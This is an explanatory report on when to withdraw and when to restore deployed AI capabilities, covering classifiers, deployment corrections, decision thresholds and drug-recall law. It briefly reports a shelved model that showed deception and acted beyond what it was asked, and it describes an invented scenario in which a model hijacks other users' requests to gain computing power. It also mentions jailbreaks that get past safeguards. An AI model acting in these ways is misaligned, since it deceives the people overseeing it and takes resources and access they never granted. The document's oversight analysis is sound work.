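# When to withdraw a deployed AI capability, and what should justify bringing it back

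## What it means to withdraw an AI capability

Withdrawing an AI capability means taking a model, or a function built on one, out of use after people have started using it. A company may do this because the system gives dangerous answers, because criminals have found a use for it, or because a government orders it. The capability may return days or months later, or never. Written rules have governed the withdrawal and return of medicines and cars for decades, but AI developers and regulators have no settled standard of evidence for withdrawing a capability or restoring it.

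### The parts of an AI feature

A chatbot or coding assistant consists of several parts, though the user sees one product. The main part is the model, a very large file of numbers (its weights) that the developer sets through training. The developer usually keeps this file on its own servers, which receive the user's request and return the answer. With each request, the developer also sends the model written instructions about its role and limits. Smaller AI systems called safety classifiers detect and block dangerous requests or outputs. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send messages. The user reaches the model through an app, or through another firm's software that connects to it over an API, an interface that lets programs send requests automatically.

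A company can switch off most of these parts separately. The model can still chat without web search, and firms that connect through the API may notice nothing if the app closes. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it sold one model under two names. Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. When a classifier flagged a request, which happened in under 5% of sessions, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders, ran without the cybersecurity blocks. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that would drop the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cybersecurity ones. A customer's ability to find software vulnerabilities with the model therefore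 depended on their account, and Anthropic could remove that ability without changing the weights.

Blocking an ability with a classifier is less reliable than withdrawing the whole model, because the model still has the ability. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, can restore access to it. Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, but wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

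### Terms

Suppose a company finds that its assistant has answered some questions about drug doses incorrectly. The company could respond in several ways, each with its own name.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Any step that takes a deployed capability out of use for some or all users | The company removes dose answers, for whatever reason and however long |
| Suspension | A withdrawal meant to be temporary, while someone gathers evidence or repairs a fault | Dose answers go dark for two weeks while pharmacists check them |
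| Recall | Repairing, retrieving or disabling a product already in users' hands | The company disables the dose function in bedside devices that hospitals have bought |
| Restriction | Keeping the capability in use, but for fewer users, tasks or places | Only pharmacists' accounts still get dose answers |
| Rollback | Replacing the current version with an earlier one | Everyone returns to last month's model, which did not make the error |
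| Reinstatement | Returning a withdrawn capability to use, in full or with conditions | Dose answers return, at first for hospitals only |

Withdrawal is the general term, and one episode can involve several of the others. The word does not imply danger. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it would remove the model from its subscription plans on 23 June, leaving it available for a separate charge, and would restore it once it had enough computing capacity. That is a restriction with a commercial cause. The conditions for return were different when Anthropic suspended both models in 2026 under a US government order.

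European law uses two of these words more narrowly. In *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, "withdrawal" covers only measures that stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. "Recall" covers getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority other than for private purposes, so a hospital that loses access to an assistant it already uses has had it recalled. The distinction suits physical goods, which can be split into those already sold and those still in stock. Shutting down a hosted model's server ends supply to new customers and disables the system for existing ones at the same time, so it probably counts as both. The wording matters because the Act's enforcement powers use the two words in these senses.

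Neither a decision not to release a model nor an ordinary outage is a withdrawal, though both resemble one. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. OpenAI made this decision for safety reasons, but no customer lost anything because none had the model. OpenAI also had no dependent services to consider and no record of public use to weigh. In an outage, users do lose the service, but nobody has decided that they should, and it returns as soon as the systems work again.

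### From limits on one user to full shutdown

Between leaving a model alone and shutting it down lies a wide range of smaller steps. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted them into five classes:

- **Limits on users.** The developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps an "allowlist" of approved customers who retain access when everyone else loses it.
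- **Limits on frequency.** It caps the number of prompts per hour, the number of users, or the number of applications that outside firms may build on the model.
- **Limits on capabilities.** It filters outputs, shortens the stretch of text the model can take into account at once, stops customers from training the model further, or prevents it from setting itself new goals.
- **Limits on uses.** It bars high-stakes applications, offers only a narrower version of the model, or cuts the model off from outside tools.
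- **Shutdown.** It pulls the model from the market, cuts power to the servers, or destroys the model and its data. It can add a moratorium on redeployment until independent reviewers approve.

Developers need measures short of shutdown because shutdown breaks the applications that customers have built, drives some customers to competitors and, in certain industries, could lead to deaths. A developer whose only option is shutdown will hesitate to use it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for milder measures such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown. The milder measures depend on the developer knowing where the danger lies. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company facing many jailbreaks considers keeping access open for its approved customers. It concludes that the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts, and cuts off everyone.

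O'Brien and colleagues also set out a four-stage procedure adapted from incident response in cybersecurity. In the preparation stage, the developer works out which harms to watch for, which findings will trigger which response, and who has the authority to decide. Monitoring draws on repeated tests of the deployed model, logs, user complaints and news reports, and analysts sort the alerts into real incidents, harmless known activity and false alarms. In the execution stage, the developer first stops the harm from spreading (containment) and then removes its cause (remediation), while alerting the authorities and moving critical customers to a substitute. In the recovery stage, it tests the repair, ideally with outside auditors, decides whether to restore service, and reviews why its earlier checks missed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for redeploying a model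 that has proved capable of catastrophic failure.

Another of their scenarios goes through the stages in one night. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of requests to a model with internet access begin to return answers unrelated to the question. This exceeds the developer's automatic limit of 3% on unsatisfactory responses, so the API closes to all but a few essential customers, who keep getting strange answers. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone is hacking the requests. With the chief executive asleep, the team leader shuts the model down on the authority of a written plan. The team discovers only afterwards that the model itself had been taking over other users' requests to gain computing power for a task. Both the restriction and the shutdown came before anyone knew the cause. Bringing the model back would have required knowing the cause, and in the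 scenario the company never brings it back.

Published company plans cover only part of this procedure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company detects, investigates, contains and reports safety incidents, but its section on incidents includes no conditions for withdrawing a model, no fallback and no test for bringing the model back. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) found that leading developers' published documents about the AI they use internally identify someone with the authority to widen a deployment but no one with the authority to narrow it. Such a person may well exist, since the finding concerns only what the companies have made public. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress since July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle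 or suspend their models, according to a report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

### How AI differs from a car or a drug

The developer of a hosted model can withdraw a capability by changing the version on its own servers, and within minutes every user has the new version, the old one or no access. By contrast, a drugmaker withdrawing a medicine has to reach pharmacies and patients' homes, and a carmaker has to persuade owners to come in for a repair. Briefly suspending a hosted model's capability is therefore technically easy, and so is restoring it if the alarm proves false.

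Harm can spread just as fast, because every customer uses the same model. A fault reaches all of them at once, and a jailbreak that one person posts online may work for millions of accounts the same afternoon. The danger can also grow after release even if the model doesn't change, so pre-launch tests can go out of date. O'Brien and colleagues point out that users keep finding ways to get more out of a model, for example by connecting it to tools or running it in a loop as an autonomous agent. Other companies' models can add to the danger too, as in the jailbreak scenario, where the attackers use a competitor's leaked system to help write their prompts.

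All of this holds only while the developer controls access. Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and each downloader then has a complete working copy. The developer can delete the download page and warn people, but the copies will still work, and their owners can remove the safeguards. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes OpenAI's reasoning in 2025: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their framework because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable against them. Published weights are harder to recall than a defective car, which has a registered owner, so developers have to make the main decision about them before release. In some intermediate cases, a partner company holds a copy of the weights and serves its own customers, so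 a shutdown depends on that partner's cooperation.

### What remains after shutdown

Switching off a model stops new outputs. It does nothing about old ones, such as code that engineers have already installed or a diagnosis that a doctor has already copied into a patient's file. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the phrase of the title for everything that outlasts an AI system in the institutions that used it, and distinguishes six kinds:

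- public distrust of the institution
- responsibility for repairs that nobody has taken on
- skills that staff have lost
- records that still contain the system's classifications
- work routines that still assume its outputs
- harm to particular people that no one has put right

The evidence for these is uneven. Frimpong's well-documented case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud, with dual nationality as one of the risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, long after the system was shut down, and government reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The system did most of this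 damage while it was running, and removing it did not repair the damage. The case is solid evidence for that point, which is narrower than the word "debris" suggests.

The second case is an experimental recruiting tool that Amazon built between 2014 and 2017 and dropped because it marked down women's applications. Frimpong concedes that no public evidence shows a lasting effect on Amazon's hiring and that the after-effects are inferred. The argument about lost skills also relies on older automation research, which found that people who hand over routine work become worse at stepping in when the machine fails. Such a loss is plausible in hospitals or benefits offices that have used AI for years, but it wasn't measured in either case.

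Frimpong's remedy is a checklist for withdrawals. An organisation would write down what triggered the withdrawal, preserve the system's outputs and decision logs, check its records for contamination, test whether staff can still do the work unaided, keep a route open for complaints, and name an officer responsible for what is left over. The logs would also be needed later to show that a repaired system avoids the old mistakes. Frimpong recognises that an organisation following these steps would be compiling evidence against itself, and expects the checklist to work only where regulators or large customers demand it and the law gives some protection to those who report honestly.

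The most immediate effect of a shutdown is that customers' own services stop working. This was mostly not a problem in early withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it had been inventing facts. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither system was available long enough for many services to depend on it, and they worry that companies will become less willing to pull models as more services do. Delay then makes a withdrawal more disruptive, even if the evidence of harm stays the same.

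### Planning a fallback

A fallback is what users get in place of the withdrawn capability. It might be an older model, conventional software or a human service, or, for a few critical customers, continued access to the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree on the fallback before anything goes wrong and write it into their contracts. A hospital cannot recruit and train replacement staff on the day it loses its software. To avoid contractual pressure to restore a dangerous model, they also advise developers to exempt emergencies from any guarantee of continuous service and to settle refunds in advance. A developer can suspend a feature on weaker evidence if it knows its customers will cope.

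Each kind of fallback can fail. An older model may share the fault, so the company in the overnight scenario refuses to bring back any earlier version until it has checked them all. Human staff may be out of practice, if Frimpong is right about lost skills. A substitute can confuse people about which model they are using. Anthropic undertook to tell users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5, yet the 2026 article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting, and that the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%. Results that mix two models are poor evidence about either. For some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues doubt that a fallback is the right approach, because it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start.

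## Weighing a needless withdrawal against a late one

A company deciding whether to withdraw a feature has to compare what users lose by moving to the fallback with the harm they may suffer if the feature stays on. It usually has to decide before it knows whether the harm is real, so it may withdraw a safe feature or leave a dangerous one running too long. No policy avoids both mistakes, because a company that never withdrew a safe feature would have to wait for proof every time, leaving dangerous features running in the meantime.

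### The threshold

Suppose a hospital reports that the dose assistant from the earlier example has recommended too much of a drug for a child. The company suspects a fault that affects children's doses in general. If the fault exists, leaving the feature on causes injuries valued at $2 million a day (L). The fallback is a conventional dosing table, and moving everyone to it costs users $100,000 a day in lost time (B), whether or not the fault exists.

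| | The fault is real | The fault is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Feature stays on | Loss of $2 million a day | No loss |
| Feature suspended | Loss of $100,000 a day | Loss of $100,000 a day |

Let p be the probability that the fault is real. Leaving the feature on costs pL a day on average, and suspending it costs B a day. The company should suspend it when pL exceeds B, which means when p exceeds B/L, here 5%. This threshold is low because a day of the fault costs twenty times as much as a day without the feature. If the injuries cost only $200,000 a day, the threshold would be 50%.

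Before the report arrived, the company had put p at 1% based on its tests. How far the report should raise that figure depends on how much more likely such a report is if the fault exists than if it doesn't. Hospitals will send some reports even if there is no fault, for instance when a nurse has mistyped a child's weight. Suppose this report is ten times as likely if the fault is real. The odds then rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%, and the company should suspend the feature. If the report were only five times as likely, p would be just under 5% and the company should leave the feature on.

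When the chance of a fault is 9%, about ten of every eleven suspensions will turn out to have been needless. Suspending is still cheaper by about $83,000 a day on average, because leaving a faulty capability running is so expensive. Whether the harm later proved real is therefore a poor test of whether the company was right to suspend.

Pauker and Kassirer introduced a rule of this form to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in rural Burkina Faso. They asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor treats it without further tests. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the answer as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm to one who does not. Here the treatment is a suspension, which gains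 $1.9 million a day if the fault is real and costs $100,000 if it isn't, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5% again.

Djulbegovic and colleagues say few doctors use the model because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from what doctors do. They suggest double counting is one cause, and it could easily happen with an AI feature too. If the fault spoils one answer in 10,000, that frequency belongs in L, the daily loss from a faulty feature. An analyst who also lowers p because bad answers are rare has counted the rarity twice and will suspend the feature too late. Another cause is that people don't weigh all losses equally. A hospital that gives an injury three times the weight of an equally costly loss of convenience would set the threshold at 1.7% instead of 5%.

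### Switching costs

The example has so far assumed that the company can switch the feature off and on for free. With p hovering around 5%, it would do so after every complaint. But customers have to change their software and procedures each time. If each switch costs $600,000 and the company expects to stay in the new state for 30 days, any change costs an extra $20,000 a day. Withdrawal is then worthwhile only if pL exceeds $120,000, which means p is above 6%. Return is worthwhile only if pL is below $80,000, which means p is below 4%. Between 4% and 6%, the company should leave the feature as it is, on or off. Two companies with the same evidence can therefore both be right to leave their features alone, even if one feature is on and the other is off.

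With a switching cost K and a horizon of T days, the threshold for withdrawing a feature is (B + K/T)/L and the threshold for restoring it is (B − K/T)/L. The gap widens as the horizon shrinks. Over ten days the thresholds are 8% and 2%, and with six days or fewer left, restoring the feature is never worthwhile. AI developers often face short horizons because they replace their models often. If a successor is due next week, the company may do better to leave the old feature off even after clearing it. A company that already expects to restore the feature within the 30 days should count the cost of both switches before it withdraws, which raises the withdrawal threshold to 7%.

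In the example, p is 9% and must fall below 4% before the feature returns. That requires evidence about two and a half times as likely if there is no fault as if there is one. An absence of new complaints doesn't provide it, because nobody is using the feature.

### Harm without a price or a remedy

The formula needs a figure for L, and injuries have no market price. The company can partly avoid this problem by calculating how large L must be for suspension to be the better choice. At a probability of 9%, L must be more than about $1.1 million a day. The company then has to judge only whether the suspected injuries are worse than that, without putting an exact value on an injured child.

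This formula doesn't work for catastrophes. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, L could be $10 billion a day or far more, and the threshold falls to 0.001% or lower. Nobody can tell from a handful of reports whether a probability is above or below 0.001%. For harms this large, the formula probably shows only that any credible evidence is enough to justify withdrawal, and a company would do better with a rule based on severity alone.

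Some decisions also can't be reversed. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a society that chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. The benefit and the possible damage both grow with use, and for a single period the threshold is the same as here, benefit divided by damage. In one version, society can't cut back in the second period, even if it has discovered the damage by then. With the example's figures, and with the second period mattering almost as much as the first, full use is justified only if p is below about 2.6%. At 5%, it is best to begin at half scale. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in roughly this position. One that hosts the model has less reason for such caution, unless its customers can no longer work without it.

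### Waiting for evidence

A company that expects better evidence soon may prefer to wait for it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, draws on the theory of real options, which treats the chance to decide later as valuable. Before taking a step with a cost it can't recover, a firm should require more than a bare expected profit, because waiting may show that the step was a mistake.

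Suppose a test that will settle whether the dose fault exists is under way. If the company suspends the feature now, it pays $600,000 and will probably pay another $600,000 to restore it when the test shows it is safe. If the company waits, it pays $600,000 only if the test confirms the fault, which has a 9% chance of happening. Waiting saves about $1.1 million in expected switching costs, but it loses $83,000 a day, the amount by which the expected injuries exceed the benefit to users. The company should therefore wait if the result will arrive within 13 days, even though p is well above the 6% threshold, because that threshold applies only when no new evidence is coming.

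The figure depends heavily on the switching cost. If customers could move to the fallback at no cost, waiting would save nothing, and the company should suspend first and test afterwards. The theory also applies only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites earlier work by Adner and Levinthal, who hold that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if the downside is bounded and there will be a meaningful decision to make later. A suspected catastrophe does not have a bounded downside, and a company that keeps commissioning new tests without setting a date for the decision does not meet the second condition.

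### Losing field data

Suspending a feature stops the evidence about it as well as the harm. The company no longer sees real questions and answers or receives complaints, so a safe feature may stay off because nobody can show that it is safe. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models this problem for products whose value to society is uncertain. In the model, an authority receives noisy evidence about a product only while it is on the market, and withdrawal is final. The authority does best to keep a product on the market for a while after its expected value turns negative, because further use may show that it is good.

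In the other version of Gans's model, society can cut back at will, and one period of full use reveals for certain whether the damage is real. With the example's figures, using the technology then makes sense up to a damage probability of about 9.5%, nearly double the simple threshold. At 9%, leaving the feature on is therefore better than suspending it. The expected loss is $83,000 a day in the first period, but there is a 91% chance that the feature proves safe and earns $100,000 a day in the second. The expected gain is slightly larger than the loss.

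The reversal depends on use being the only way to learn. If the company could learn as much in the same time by testing the feature offline, it could suspend the feature, avoid the first period's loss and still collect the second period's gain. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) concluded that society should adopt transformative technologies gradually. Gans traces the disagreement to their model's assumption that knowledge of the risks comes with time, however little anyone uses the technology.

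The right assumption depends on the harm. Pharmacists can run thousands of stored questions through the dose assistant while it is offline, so suspending it loses little information. Offline tests are much less informative about harms that depend on what users do over weeks or months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Restricting a feature instead of withdrawing it can preserve some of the data. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analysed systems that are first released to a limited group of users, then either released generally or withdrawn by a regulator. Their example is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. In their model, the chance that a limited release produces information is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of users, κ is the number at which information is certain, and α is below 1, which makes small groups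 disproportionately informative. If α were one half and κ were the whole user base, a group of 4% would have a 20% chance of producing information. In the dose example, the expected harm of keeping the feature on for that group, net of benefit, would be about $3,300 a day instead of $83,000. The value of α is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it for an AI feature. The company would also have to choose users who can catch a wrong answer, such as hospital pharmacists.

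### Who should have to prove what

With little evidence, people can disagree widely about p, and they often end up arguing about who has to prove the point. Statutes settle this for medicines and cars. The general case for putting the burden on the maker rests on the precautionary principle. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage (quoted in Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026, *Regulation and responsible innovation*). The later Wingspread statement is stronger, holding that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), who quote it in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, take the proponent of a drug to be its manufacturer and think regulators probably applied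 the principle in many drug withdrawals.

Applied to a deployed AI feature, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A serious signal is a credible reason to suspect severe harm, though it isn't proof.
2. While the evidence is inconclusive the feature must be either on or off, so one side loses by default.
3. The maker can investigate more cheaply than anyone else, because it holds the model, the logs and the test results.
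4. The maker earns money while the feature is on and other people bear much of the harm, so it will investigate slowly if doubt keeps the feature running.
5. Therefore, once there is a serious signal, the feature should stay off until the maker has shown that the harm is unlikely.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, although the company can also restrict a capability instead of withdrawing it or leaving it fully available. The third has some support from Figueroa and colleagues, who modelled a firm and a regulator that can each investigate a product's harms. In their model, it is efficient to give the main responsibility to whichever can investigate at lower cost. They assign it to firms for digital platforms and to regulators for aerospace, where innovation needs scarce capital and talent and the methods for assessing harm are well established. The model fits AI only loosely, because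 its firm investigates only before release and its products, unlike a hosted AI model, can't be easily modified by anyone.

On the fourth premise, Henry and colleagues show that an unregulated firm never withdraws a product if its profit is the same whether the product is good or bad. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, a firm that expects the regulator to leave the product alone when in doubt has no reason to investigate, because proof of harm would only bring it fines. Real companies also have reputations to protect, and customers can sue them. Henry and colleagues find that making the firm pay for all the damage aligns its interests with society's, provided that its profit includes all the benefit the product creates. The premise is therefore strongest where victims can't trace their injuries to the feature.

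The premises support a duty on the maker to investigate, but the maker could do that with the feature still on. Switching it off is justified only if the expected harm also exceeds the benefit. Figueroa and colleagues reach a similar result for regulators. They find that a ban without proof is efficient when the expected harm is very large. When the expected harm is moderate, they would raise fines and forbid such bans, because a regulator who cares about consumers and ignores profits will ban too much.

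If critics had to show that the dose fault was more likely than not, the feature would stay on at a fault probability of 49%, with expected injury costs of $980,000 a day against a benefit of $100,000. A threshold of 5% puts most of the burden of proof on the maker, without any appeal to precaution. If L were only twice B, the threshold would be 50%, and the burden would be about even.

The main objection to the precautionary argument is that withdrawal harms people too. Without the feature, someone may get a worse answer from the dosing table, or no answer. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* lists the loss of effective medicines and of public confidence among the drawbacks of withdrawing drugs. Figueroa and colleagues cite the US ban on thalidomide, which averted severe harm, and the US ban on cyclamate sweeteners, which removed a product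 for which other countries found little evidence of harm. If withdrawing a feature could also cause serious damage, the precautionary principle counts as much against withdrawal as for it, so the decision depends on which harm is greater.

Decision-makers may not make that comparison fairly. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts too much weight on the harm it causes by acting and too little on the harm it causes by failing to act, partly to avoid blame. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (Pearce, 2026) distinguishes the visible victim of a bad drug from the invisible one who dies waiting for a good drug. Pearce's commentary concerns delays before approval, not withdrawals, and its claim that caution causes thousands of deaths for each life it saves goes well beyond the evidence it presents. The bias may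 also be weaker for a popular AI feature, because people who lose a feature they were using know what they lost and complain, while patients who never received a new drug don't know what they missed.

### Error rates that depend on the disease

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) applies similar reasoning to drug approval. A clinical trial can lead the FDA to approve a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error) or to reject one that does (a Type II error). The conventional design limits the chance of a Type I error to 2.5%, whatever the disease. Isakov and colleagues instead calculated which error rates would do patients the least harm, and found that these rates varied widely between diseases.

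Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in a working version with the same title. They assume that a new drug is equally likely to work or to have only side effects, and they measure harm on a scale where death counts as 1. Approving a useless drug does 0.07 of harm per patient, a figure they take from US data on injuries from medical treatment. The harm per patient of rejecting an effective drug equals the severity of the disease. To measure severity, they add the year's deaths to the years that patients lived with disability (weighted by how bad the disability is), and divide by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They multiply both harms by the number of patients, add the harm done by the trial itself, including the delay for everyone waiting for a good drug, and look for the trial size and pass mark with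 the lowest expected total.

| Disease | Severity | Best Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The published version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also ran the calculation in reverse and found that a conventional trial, with a 2.5% Type I error rate and a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, would be best for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 and about 17,500 patients.

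An error rate of 27.9% means that 27.9% of useless drugs would pass the trial. Since nearly all effective drugs would pass too, about 22% of approved drugs would be useless. The harm from each kind of error also implies a threshold like the one for the dose assistant. The FDA should approve a pancreatic cancer drug unless the probability that it is useless exceeds 91%, while the threshold for a prostate cancer drug is 42%.

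The ranking of the diseases is more believable than the figures. The method counts the whole burden of a disease as the harm of rejecting one drug, although it assumes the drug has only a modest effect, an eighth of a standard deviation. That probably makes the rates for deadly diseases too lenient. The method also assumes that side effects do the same harm for every drug, although Montazerhodjat and Lo note that results from earlier trials could refine this estimate.

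The FDA has since moved towards Bayesian methods, though not necessarily towards error rates that vary with the disease. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that, under its 2026 draft guidance, the agency accepts more flexible designs but scrutinises them more closely in advance. *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a comment on the draft, points out that the first design approach the draft proposes is still to calibrate the trial to its Type I error rate.

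The work of Isakov and colleagues is a reason not to require the same standard of proof for withdrawing every AI feature. A translation tool that is a refugee's only way to talk to a doctor should stay on at a level of suspicion that would justify suspending a photo filter.

### Whether return should be harder than first release

Even with an unchanged threshold, a company needs more evidence to bring a feature back than it needed to launch it. Suppose the company confirms the dose fault and repairs it, and that such repairs work 80% of the time. Before testing, the probability that the feature is still faulty is 20%, whereas at launch it was 1%, already below the 4% threshold. To bring it down to 4%, the company needs test results that are six times as likely if the repair worked as if it failed.

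Some would go further and lower the threshold itself for a returning feature, say from 4% to 1%. One argument is that the company put the risk at 1% before launch and the fault was there, so its testing may be less reliable than it believed. Another is that a company with more to gain has more reason to gamble on testing a product it doubts. For this reason, *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) suggests that the FDA might accept weaker evidence for less lucrative drugs. At the paper's figure of $200 million per trial, if useless drugs pass 2.5% of the time, the gamble is profitable on average for any company that expects more than $8 billion from approval. Tests of an AI feature cost far less, and a company can repeat them privately until one comes out well.

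The argument against a lower threshold is that it counts the incident twice, because the 20% estimate already reflects the incident. At a probability of 2%, the dose assistant's expected harm is $40,000 a day and its benefit is $100,000, so keeping it off until the probability falls to 1% costs users a net $60,000 a day. A returning feature also has a record of real use, which a new one lacks, and engineers who have found a fault know where to look for it.

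A stricter threshold for bringing a feature back would also give its maker a reason to avoid suspending it and to avoid looking for faults, much like the firm in Figueroa and colleagues that gains nothing by finding harm. This would be a serious drawback for AI features, because the maker is often the first to see evidence of a fault.

On balance, there is little reason to tolerate less risk when a capability is brought back, but the company's own evidence does warrant strong distrust. Outside testers could address that distrust and allow the threshold to stay at 4%, especially if the company had to commit to the tests in advance and disclose every run.

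## Legal grounds for withdrawing a medicine or recalling a car

Regulators in Europe and the United States can withdraw a medicine from sale if its risks outweigh its benefits. A US carmaker has to recall a car with a dangerous defect, however good the car is otherwise. The two tests can lead to opposite decisions about the same product, so anyone writing rules for AI has to choose between them or decide where each applies.

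### European law on medicines

No company may sell a medicine in the European Union without a marketing authorisation from a national authority or the European Commission. Under Article 116 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines, the authorities must suspend, revoke or vary the authorisation if they conclude that any of these is true:

- the medicine is harmful
- it lacks therapeutic efficacy, meaning that it cannot produce therapeutic results
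- its balance of risk and benefit is not favourable
- its composition is not what the company declared

Varying an authorisation means changing its terms, for instance by removing one use or lowering the maximum dose. The same finding can therefore lead to a restriction or to complete removal. Authorities may also act if the company's application contained incorrect information or the company has not met a condition of its authorisation. They may suspend or revoke an authorisation only for reasons given in the directive. Article 117 lets them stop supply and withdraw existing stock from the market on similar grounds.

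The directive requires authorities to act "if the view is taken" that one of the grounds applies. It sets no standard of evidence, so they decide how much evidence is enough.

Articles 107i to 107k set out an urgent procedure for new safety concerns. A member state or the Commission starts it when safety data lead it to consider suspending a medicine, or when a company reports that it has stopped selling one for safety reasons. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) then assesses the evidence, normally within 60 days. The EMA announces the procedure on the working day after the committee meeting that takes it up, or sooner if necessary. If only one member state has authorised the medicine, that state handles the problem alone. A state that cannot wait for the committee may suspend the medicine on its own territory at once, but must explain its reasons to the other states and the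 EU bodies by the next working day. That suspension lasts until a final decision.

A new law will replace these articles. According to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, Directive (EU) 2026/2649 appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026. It enters into force on 23 December, but most of its provisions apply only from December 2028. It repeals Directive 2001/83/EC, as shown by its full title, reproduced in InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026). Article 116 should therefore govern withdrawals for about two more years.

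Article 195 of the reform's compromise text (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps the four grounds for withdrawal in Article 116 and adds a fifth, a serious risk to the environment or public health that the company has not sufficiently addressed. Authorities may act on the new ground but do not have to. A company that stops selling a medicine would have to declare whether it did so on one of the legal grounds for withdrawal, even if it stopped selling only outside the EU. In exceptional circumstances, patients already taking a withdrawn medicine could keep receiving it for a transitional period.

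### US law on medicines

The US grounds are in section 355(e) of title 21 of the United States Code. After giving the company notice and the chance of a hearing, the Secretary of Health must withdraw approval of a drug on any of five findings:

1. Experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe under the approved conditions of use.
2. New evidence, taken together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe" under those conditions.
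3. New information shows a lack of substantial evidence that the drug has the effect its label promises.
4. The company has failed to file required patent information after a written reminder.
5. The application contains an untrue statement of a material fact.

The first two findings differ in who has to prove what. The first requires the FDA, which normally exercises the Secretary's powers, to show danger, while the second requires it to show only that the case for safety no longer holds. Courts have read a parallel clause on animal drugs as requiring the FDA to produce new evidence that raises serious questions about safety, after which the maker has to prove the drug safe. This is close to the precautionary argument about AI features.

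The statute does not mention benefits, but in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979) the Supreme Court treated a drug as unsafe if the possibility of therapeutic benefit does not offset its potential to kill or injure. The FDA also weighs risks against benefits. *Drug Products That Have Been Withdrawn from the U.S. Market* (2012), a list of withdrawals since 2000, quotes the agency's conclusion that the "overall risk versus benefit profile" of the painkiller Bextra was unfavourable. It also includes Orlaam, whose maker stopped selling it because its benefits no longer outweighed its risks once less toxic treatments existed. A drug can therefore fail this test even if neither the drug nor what doctors know about it has changed.

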